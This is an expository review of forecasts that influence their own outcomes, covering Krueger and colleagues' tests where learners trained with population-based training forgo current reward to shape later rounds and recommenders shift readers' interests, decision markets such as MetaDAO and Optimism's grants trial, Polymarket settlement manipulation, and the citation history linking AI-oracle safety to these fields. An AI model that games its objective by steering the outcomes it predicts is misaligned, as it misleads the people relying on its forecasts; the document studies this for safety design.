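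In the first of two very simple tests, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes exactly 0 in the next round, and the system can predict it perfectly. The false prediction adds about 0.25 to the system's squared error in the current round, but it lowers the total error over both rounds if the first number's variance is normally larger than that.

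The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the system plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to its reward in the current round and subtracts 1 in the next. Krueger and colleagues trained the system to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. A system that mostly cooperates is responding to the hidden incentive, because it gives up reward now to get more in the next round.

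Systems trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a method in which many copies learn side by side. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst fifth of the copies with duplicates of the best fifth, then slightly changes each copy's training settings. With this method the copies often failed, and failures were more common in large populations and with more frequent replacement.

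Each copy's objective was still to do well only in the current round, but the selection step compared copies by rewards that depended on their earlier moves. Copies that always cooperate earn 0 per round and copies that always defect earn −0.5, so selection tends to spread the cooperators. A larger population is more likely to contain cooperators.

Some systems failed without any selection. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when Krueger and colleagues set up its starting point carefully. Otherwise it always learned to defect. A system that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and mostly defects after defecting, when the reward is −0.5. Q-learning's average reward for defecting is then no higher than for cooperating, although defecting would earn 0.5 more in any given round. The players who took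 only box B may have reasoned in a similar way if they treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*. They run one copy of the environment per learner and move each learner to a different copy after every round. A learner that gives up reward now to make the next round easier passes the benefit to the learner that takes its place, so selection no longer favours it. Context swapping restored nearly normal behaviour in both tests and stopped the failures of Q-learning. But in populations of ten with replacement after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

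The remedy wouldn't help with the crowdfunding campaign, where the forecast changes the event the system is scored on. An exaggerated forecast therefore earns its reward before the swap. Scoring a second, unpublished forecast removes this kind of incentive.

Context swapping also failed in a more realistic simulation. Krueger and colleagues modelled a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers grew more interested in whatever the site put at the top, and they visited more often if they liked it. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict their clicks. In 20 trials, population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Part of this extra change was a side effect of better predictions. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained with population-based training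 shifted the readers more only when accuracy was above 60%.

Swapping the recommenders between sites did not noticeably reduce the shift. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method doesn't suit this setting, because the sites' readers drift apart and a recommender trained on one audience may be wrong for another. The simulation also makes readers change whatever the recommender does, so some shift was certain. The experiment can therefore show that selection speeds up the shift, but not how large the effect would be among real readers.

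These learners were tiny, and none of them was a language model forecasting an event that it could influence.

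## Decision markets in use

Few organisations have let market prices determine their decisions. Hewlett-Packard's managers and the parties covered by the Iowa Electronic Markets were free to ignore the prices. Hahn and Tetlock's collection of essays from a December 2004 conference covers conditional markets on that year's presidential election.

Groups that run cryptocurrency projects have gone further in using decision markets. Many are *decentralised autonomous organisations*, or DAOs, whose members hold tokens and vote on how to spend a common fund. A DAO already has a token whose price traders care about, and software that can carry out a decision without further approval.

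### MetaDAO's proposal markets

MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has used markets to decide proposals since November 2023, first its own and then those of other groups. Under the rule described in Bankless' *The beauty of futarchy*, each proposal opens two markets in the group's token. Trades in one count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the other count only if it fails. If the average "pass" price over the trading period is at least 3% above the average "fail" price, the software carries out the proposal. For example, if the "fail" price averages $10.00, the "pass" price must average at least $10.30.

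A trader who deposits $100 receives 100 pass dollars and 100 fail dollars, and only one set will be worth anything after the decision. If she spends her pass dollars on tokens and the proposal fails, she can redeem her fail dollars for the full $100. In effect, the software cancels every trade in the market for the option not taken.

The markets have sometimes overruled the people in charge. MetaDAO's traders approved destroying some of its tokens against the team's wishes, and holders of the fund mtnCapital got their money back after a market approved its liquidation. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* counts at least a dozen teams with proposals on MetaDAO's platform, which has handled roughly a hundred proposals in all.

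Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* puts total trading since the platform's relaunch in May 2024 at only $2.26 million. One group, Sanctum, drew 1,648 participants over four decisions, more than the older DAOs Lido and Ethereum Name Service attracted in 2024, but Galaxy warns that some may have come in the hope of free tokens. Other groups drew few participants, partly because many kept ordinary voting alongside the markets. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* states that MetaDAO has since begun to put part of each new project's trading funds into its decision markets, which gives traders more to trade against.

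None of these figures shows whether the decisions were good, because nobody can observe what a token would have been worth if the decision had gone the other way.

MetaDAO's founder described the best-known attempt at manipulation in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*. Ben Hawkins proposed to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens below the market price and spent $250,000 trying to get the proposal through, much of it on tokens in the pass market. Other traders sold to him, and the proposal failed. The founder presents this as proof that such markets resist manipulation, and it is a good sign.

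But Hawkins got back everything he spent in the pass market, and the traders who sold to him there earned nothing. People who trade against a manipulator in an ordinary prediction market expect to keep his losses, but those who trade against him in a decision market's pass market are paid only if they fail to block him.

A proposer can also raise the pass price by promising to buy a large block of tokens if his plan passes. The promise makes the tokens worth more in that event, however poor the plan is, so the higher price is in a sense accurate. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* lists attacks that raise the pass price without creating matching value, and concludes that human reviewers have to screen the proposals.

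### The Optimism grants trial

The most carefully documented trial took place in 2025 at Optimism, a blockchain network that gives grants to projects building on it and on related blockchains. Optimism wanted to attract deposits, measured as *total value locked*, the dollar value of the assets users have placed in a project. For each of 22 projects, forecasters estimated how much its deposits would grow over 84 days if it received 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The five projects with the highest forecasts received grants. Optimism's Grants Council, which normally awards the grants, also chose five projects from the same list.

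The markets used play money. Optimism gave larger allocations to people with a record in its governance and promised real rewards to the best forecasters. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, after the organisers had removed 4,122 suspected bots. Nearly nine in ten of the forecasters were new to Optimism's governance.

As forecasts, the prices were very poor. The markets expected the five winners to gain about $239 million in deposits between them, and they gained about $31 million. The market's favourite, Rocket Pool, had a forecast of $59 million and gained nothing, apparently because traders misunderstood which deposits counted. Optimism suggests several causes:

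- forecasters lost nothing by being wrong;
- the 50 million play tokens that stocked the markets may have served as an anchor (the ten highest forecasts all lay between $37 million and $59 million);
- some traders may have pushed prices up to win grants for projects they favoured.

Inaccurate forecasts can still rank options well. The markets and the Council selected two of the same projects, and the markets' five projects gained about $32.5 million more than the Council's top five. Most of that difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the Council had ranked sixth, one point behind the fifth. The markets' selections included the two best performers among all the selected projects and also the worst. The forecasts for the markets' fifth and sixth choices were both about $41.2 million, with a difference of about $36,000, and the fifth got the grant.

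A Council member replied that the comparison was unfair because the Council had received little more than a list of names and some members had left votes blank. The member thought a random choice from the list would have been a better control. Optimism answered that the Council had been free to collect applications as it usually does.

The grants might have gone to the wrong projects even if the forecasts had been perfect, because the forecasts covered only how much each project would grow with a grant and left out its growth without one. A project that would gain $10 million either way would rank above a project that would gain $5 million with a grant and nothing otherwise.

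Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* estimated the effect of grants on deposits by comparing projects on either side of the funding cut-off, using 8,514 daily observations. Deposits seemed to rise after a grant, but adjusting for each project's earlier trend left the estimate positive and no longer statistically significant. With five funded projects and 17 others, the test could have detected only a large effect.

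### Real money, and some small tests

Butter, the company that ran Optimism's markets, tried the idea again with real money in July 2025. Traders forecast which of four lending services would attract the most deposits on a blockchain called Unichain, and the service with the highest forecast after four days would receive $100,000 (Geer, 2025, *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols*). The grant went to Morpho. Uniswap Foundation (2025) lists $250,000 committed to Butter for the project, two and a half times the grant. A single decision among four established services is weak evidence of how well the method works.

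Smaller trials mostly show that results depend heavily on the question. Kleros ran markets on how a man named Clément would rate various films compared with those he had already rated. *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* explains that he tends to rate films he remembers liking, and to watch films he expects to like. The market estimates were closest to his actual ratings for the one film he had picked himself.

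*0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* reports markets on randomised trials that the author planned to run on himself. He ran two of the trials and scored the forecasts, but admits that turning two results into a measure of evidence is bad statistics. Because the trials were randomised, traders were forecasting a causal effect, which conditional markets usually fail to isolate.

### The price of a policy that does nothing

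Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad. A good project succeeds with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4, whether or not a proposed policy is adopted. The principal knows whether the project is good, but the traders don't, and she adopts the policy only when the project is good.

Honest, well-informed traders will price success at 0.8 if she adopts the policy and at 0.4 if she doesn't. Both prices are correct forecasts, but the policy doesn't cause the 40-percentage-point difference between them. Even if the policy did harm, cutting a good project's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.7, the prices would be 0.7 and 0.4, and adopting the policy would still look better.

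This is the decision selection bias that Hanson listed among the problems of conditional markets. The principal can remove it by occasionally letting a lottery decide and cancelling all bets when it does not. The lottery's choice does not depend on whether the project is good or bad, so both prices become 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Chen and colleagues randomised to stop traders from influencing the decision, but here no trader is trying to influence it, and the lottery corrects selection bias.

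In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a less demanding alternative, randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the system would otherwise have accepted. Bets would then have to be conditional on the random rejection, as the table shows for a principal who still knows more than the traders.

| How the decision is made, and which bets count | Price if adopted | Price if not adopted |
|---|---|---|
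| Principal adopts for good projects, all bets count | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| She also rejects 5% of good projects at random, all bets count | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| The same, but "not adopted" bets count only after a random rejection | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bets count only when a lottery decides | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the random rejections are too few to matter among all the bad projects she turned down. In the third row, both prices reflect good projects, so they correctly show that the policy adds nothing.

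Cancelling most bets can discourage trading. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from a play-money prediction site, points out that traders compare a bet with a savings account that pays perhaps 4% a year. Someone who can buy a contract worth 0.80 for 0.50 expects to gain 60% if the bet is sure to count. If only one bet in twenty counts, she expects to gain 3% and may not trade. Larger payouts for the bets that count would restore her expected gain but increase her risk.

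### Whether letting the price decide is enough

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, uses the selection problem to argue against futarchy in general. The post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point in 2015. In Dynomight's example, a company's chair is considering dismissing its chief executive. If she did, traders might conclude that she hated him and would damage the company in other ways. The share price conditional on his dismissal could then be low even if dismissing him would help the company.

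The natural reply is to take the decision away from the principal and let the closing price alone determine the action. Hanson argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack, and under this rule hidden information cannot influence the choice. In the example of the useless policy, the principal could act on her knowledge of the project only by trading on it, which would move both prices to 0.8 or both to 0.4.

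Dynomight answers that traders buy before the closing price is set, and other people may learn something in the meantime. Suppose a market will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund trades on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. A trader who expects others to discover which kind B is should pay more for B than for A. If B always lands heads, its price rises and she wins. Otherwise its price collapses, the market flips A, and she gets her money back.

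Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold and promised to reveal the truth about coin B a day before the close. The price of B rose to about 90%. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that such a price is badly biased, and attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. If the market followed the revelation perfectly, the early price of B should be 100%. On his assumptions, 90% is right if there is about a 14% chance that the market flips the wrong coin anyway.

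By the close, as Dynomight accepts, the bias had gone. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which it lasts to the end. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that the truth about coin B comes out. A closing or a revelation is equally likely to come first, so the fair price of B is

0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.74.

If the market closes first, B, the worse coin, is flipped. This loses only one percentage point, but the same formula gives a price of 0.62 for a trick coin with a 45% chance of heads, and that coin would also be chosen over A.

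Nate Soares, commenting on Dynomight's post, argued that nobody should bid an option into first place without believing that it is the best, because the bid may cause the option to be chosen. He compared the early prices to bids on amputating a cancer patient's leg. A trader can safely buy while the operation looks unlikely, in case a scan later shows that it would help, but she would sell if her purchase were about to send the patient to surgery.

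His argument works when no more information is coming. In the version with random closing, a trader who puts B in the lead by buying it at 0.65 loses 0.06 on average if the market closes first. If the truth comes out first, she has a 59% chance of gaining 0.35 and otherwise gets a refund. Overall, she expects to make about 0.07 by promoting a coin she thinks is worse.

To address the bias, Hanson recommends holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option, and measuring prices over a short, announced period. MetaDAO averages prices over the whole trading period. This reduces the effect of a last-minute purchase, but it also includes early prices, which the bias affects most.

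Dynomight also claims to prove that no payout formula can make traders always bid what they believe. Suppose the market flips a coin only if its price closes above some level, which happens half the time, and cancels all bets otherwise. Two traders agree that heads has a 0.7 chance when the price closes above the level. When it closes below, one puts the chance at 0.1 and the other at 0.5, so their overall estimates are 0.4 and 0.6. They disagree only about cases in which both get a refund, so they would bid the same price under any formula. The first version of the proof assumed only that the traders agreed on the average outcome when bets count. After a reader objected, Dynomight required them to agree on the whole distribution of prices and outcomes in those cases.

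The corrected argument is sound and close to Othman and Sandholm's impossibility proof for deterministic decision rules, but it doesn't show that the market will choose badly. Another commenter pointed out that futarchy only needs to rank the best option first, and that a second market prices the alternative. The theorem also assumes that every bet below the level is cancelled, so it doesn't cover a principal who sometimes flips the coin anyway. Dynomight accepts that randomising works but has drawbacks, and thinks that without it people should treat conditional prices like observational statistics.

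### Traders who move the event

A contract can also fail because its holder can change the result, like the employee who forecast that her project would be late and then delayed it. A clear example is a contract that the prediction market Polymarket launched in February 2026, which pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push the price up.

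Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window after the launch. The jump was nearly four times as large when the contract was close to even odds. About a quarter of the resulting price movement then reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would not.

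They classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. In normal windows, a side priced at 90% or more just before the close lost 1% of the time. In manipulated windows, such a side lost 34% of the time when a late push went against it. They attribute $8.2 million of gains over two months to 821 of the roughly 243,000 wallets that traded the contract, and $7.6 million of losses to ordinary traders.

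Dai and colleagues could not observe intent, so they identified manipulators by their profits, and the $8.2 million partly reflects how they chose the wallets. A change in Polymarket's rules gives better evidence of manipulation. In August 2026 the site began to settle the contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the last 60 seconds. This makes a ten-second push on the price about a sixth as effective. The burst of late trading largely disappeared, and late pushes stopped deciding outcomes. Wallets that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it.

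Grant markets have the same weakness, because a rich trader who has bet on a project can deposit money in it before the measuring date. Optimism measured deposits as a seven-day average, so she would have had to keep the money there for about a week.

### Prices that sway events

A price can also change an event without any trader intending it. Nechepurenko (2026) argues in *Price as Focal Point* that a visible price lets donors, journalists and politicians coordinate, because each knows that the others have seen it. In 2024, Polymarket's odds that Joe Biden would withdraw from the presidential race rose from about 19% before his June debate to about 50% the next day, and commentators discussed the odds as well as the debate.

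Nechepurenko expects a move in a prediction market's price to matter only if it lasts, traders broadly agree on its direction, and no small group dominates the trading. Donald Trump's price rose by 11 cents after the debate and by the same amount after the attempt on his life in July. Four hours later, only 2 cents of the debate gain remained, while the gain after the attempt had held in full, so he rates the latter as a far stronger signal.

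He did not test whether donors or voters responded more to it, and he had to estimate two of the three components of his index by judgement. He also cites earlier research that found the effects of public forecasts on behaviour to be mixed and often overstated. To estimate a reaction function, a researcher would need prices that moved for reasons unrelated to the event being predicted, but the debate and the shooting changed both Trump's price and his prospects.

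## Which literatures cite one another

Researchers in at least five fields have studied forecasts that influence their own outcomes. Economists and sociologists argued from 1928 to the 1950s about whether public predictions of social events could be correct. Hanson's 1999 proposal began the work on decision markets. AI safety researchers were designing oracles by 2012, and machine-learning researchers have studied performative prediction since 2020. Philosophers ask what a person should believe when her belief affects whether it is true.

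Hilary Greaves's 2013 article *Epistemic Decision Theory* is a central work in the philosophers' discussion. Oesterheld and colleagues note that some of Greaves's cases involve people who knowingly adopt an incorrect belief, and that these cases require beliefs about several things at once. For example, suppose a woman can see one child playing outside. Ten other children will each come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her degree of belief in the child she can see. If she trusts her eyes, each of the other ten will come out with probability 1/2, and she expects a total Brier score of −2.5. If she could make herself certain that there is no child in front of her, she would lose 1 point for that error, but the other ten would be sure to come out, so her total would be −1.

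The expert who steered a firm to its worse advertising campaign had the same motive, because she also scored better on more predictable events. Nobody checked the expert's false number, whereas this woman loses points for hers and still gains overall.

### Five reference lists

The table compares the reference lists of five papers, which should show whether researchers in one field were building on another. The 2014 article by Chen and colleagues on decision markets and the oracle paper by Armstrong and O'Rourke each come from within a single field. The other three papers are later and draw on several fields. "Yes" means that the list contains at least one work from that field.

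| Paper | Public prediction, 1928–1957 | Decision markets | AI oracles | Performative prediction | Greaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2014 | No | Yes | No | Too early | No |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke | No | No | Yes | Too early | No |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hudson, December 2024 version | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heitzig | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

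Chen and colleagues cite 30 works and Armstrong and O'Rourke cite 19, but the two lists share only Gneiting and Raftery's article on proper scoring rules. Heitzig cites 26 works, none of which is in either list. By contrast, 22 of the 30 works that Hudson cites are also cited in Oesterheld and colleagues' paper, which Hudson co-wrote.

The table covers only five reference lists. It includes no founding paper of performative prediction and nothing by the early economists and philosophers, so it cannot show whether those works cited the other fields.

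A "No" doesn't prove ignorance of the other work either. Chen and colleagues could hardly have used Greaves's article, which appeared in 2013, because the journal accepted theirs in September of that year. Oesterheld and colleagues call a correct forecast "self-fulfilling", a word from Merton's 1948 title, without citing him, perhaps because the expression is now part of ordinary language.

The reference lists also contain errors that would mislead an automatic count. The 2018 copy of the oracle paper is titled *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* and names its second author as O'Rourke. All three later papers cite it as *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* and spell the name "O'Rorke", so exact matching would miss all three citations. Hudson describes what seems to be the main idea of *Decision Scoring Rules*, but the reference list gives a different paper that Oesterheld and Conitzer published in the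 same year. Heitzig discloses in a footnote that an AI assistant helped to produce his text, so his list is somewhat weaker evidence of what he had read himself.

### One fixed point under several names

The crowdfunding forecast of 0.6, which is correct once backers have read it, has a different name in almost every field. Grunberg and Modigliani would have called it a correct public prediction in 1954. The economist John Muth based his 1961 theory of rational expectations on the same idea, a forecast that still holds after people have acted on it. Perdomo and colleagues would call it performatively stable. Heitzig points out that all three are the same condition, and his is the only reference list in the table that would let a reader discover this.

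Oesterheld and colleagues use Brouwer's theorem to show that a fixed point exists whenever the reaction function has no jumps. Both 1954 papers, which they don't cite, used the same method. The omission does little harm, since the proof takes one sentence and their own results concern whether an expert paid by a scoring rule would choose the fixed point, which neither 1954 paper considered. They write that, as far as they know, they are the first to link performative stability to honest prediction. This may be true of the link to scoring rules, but the idea that a public forecast is right if it still holds after it is announced was almost seventy years old.

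The different names may explain some of the missing citations. A search for "performative" would be unlikely to turn up *The Predictability of Social Events*. Hudson traces the worry that an oracle's predictions might affect outcomes to 2017 and credits Perdomo and colleagues with a more rigorous formulation in 2020. That is a fair history of the worry about oracles, but it leaves out that economists formulated the general problem mathematically in 1954.

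### What oracle researchers found again

In 2011, Chen and colleagues proposed randomising decisions. Like Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasure protocol, their method rewards a forecaster on a random branch. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle paper cites no work on decision markets, so its reference list provides no evidence that the idea came from there.

A third group of researchers can also claim a similar idea. Bengio and colleagues say they took inspiration from "counterfactual disconnection", an approach in a 2017 paper by Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy on containing AI systems. Armstrong and O'Rourke also cite that paper, but only where they assume that the developers have sealed the oracle off perfectly. Paul Christiano suggested a fourth version, which chooses training questions at random after the system has answered. These authors were in closer contact with one another than the decision-market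 researchers were, so some may have learned the idea from each other.

The clearest duplicate is a reward formula. When an oracle names the most likely of several events and reports its probability o, Armstrong and O'Rourke build the oracle's reward from an increasing convex function g. Elsewhere in the paper, they give g(o) = o² as an example of a convex function. With that choice, the reward is 2o − o² if the event happens and −o² if it doesn't, which is the same payment Othman and Sandholm had constructed seven years earlier.

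### What a missing citation cost

Armstrong and O'Rourke independently derived the right condition, so the duplication introduced no error, but they derived it only for naming the most likely event. Oracle designers could have learned from Chen and colleagues' theorem on recommendation rules which other kinds of recommendation they could reward in this way.

The lack of citations between these literatures is most likely to have mattered in Heitzig's paper. He leaves open how to estimate people's reactions to answers that his oracle doesn't publish. Decision markets have the same difficulty estimating the results of campaigns that a firm doesn't run, but his reference list includes nothing from that field.

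The 2011 remedy, a random choice with weighted scores, would remove any incentive to misreport those reactions, but it would be hard to apply to this oracle. The oracle can choose among 5,151 ranges with whole percentages at both ends, counting single numbers as ranges, or refuse to answer, which makes 5,152 options. If it published a random option for one question in a hundred, each option would be randomly chosen about once in 515,000 questions, and the network's score would need a multiplier of about that size. Hudson, who does cite the 2011 remedy, notes more generally that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

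A network that learned from similar ranges would need far fewer random answers, but some would do harm. To learn how depositors react to a forecast of 0.9, the newspaper would sometimes have to announce that a bank run was 90% likely, and the announcement would make it that likely. The decision-market papers would therefore have given Heitzig a solution to the incentive problem and a good idea of what it requires, but not a safe way to learn how people react.

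In these examples, a reader can establish at most that a published result bore directly on a problem the researchers solved again or left open. Nobody can show from reference lists that citing it would have improved their papers.

### The people who carried ideas across

A small group of authors accounts for many of the links. Vincent Conitzer co-wrote the 2009 paper on forecasters who can act after forecasting, and later wrote *Decision Scoring Rules* with Caspar Oesterheld. Oesterheld also worked on the study of reinforcement learning in versions of Newcomb's problem, a standard example in philosophical decision theory. This background may explain why the 2023 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues cites Greaves and two other works on decision theory, along with the literatures on decision markets, oracles and performative prediction. That paper covers four of the five fields, more than any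 other in the table.

Its authors came from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Toronto and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson did most of their work on it in SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, where Evan Hubinger supervised them. All three later co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Hudson then developed joint scoring rules, starting from Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result, and presented them as a way to make oracles safe.

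Some of the links depended on personal contact. Oesterheld and colleagues thank Alexander Pan and Bastian Stern for pointing them to the relevant literature, though they don't say which works. They also thank Meena Jagadeesan, the lead author of the paper on regret with performative feedback. But the oracle paper doesn't cite Greaves's 2013 article, even though Armstrong gave Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as his address and Greaves was a philosopher at the same university.

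In 2025, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij applied Othman and Sandholm's work to performative forecasts and drew on medical research into harmful prediction models.

The early economists' work went longest without being rediscovered. Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, connects Morgenstern, Merton and the 1954 papers to AI oracles. He also cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who coined "Oedipus effect" for a prediction's influence on the event it predicts. In 2025 Perdomo, the lead author of *Performative Prediction*, published *Revisiting the predictability of performative, social events*, whose title recalls Grunberg and Modigliani's. Heitzig credits that paper with settling whether a forecaster can find a correct public prediction efficiently, a question the 1954 proofs left open.
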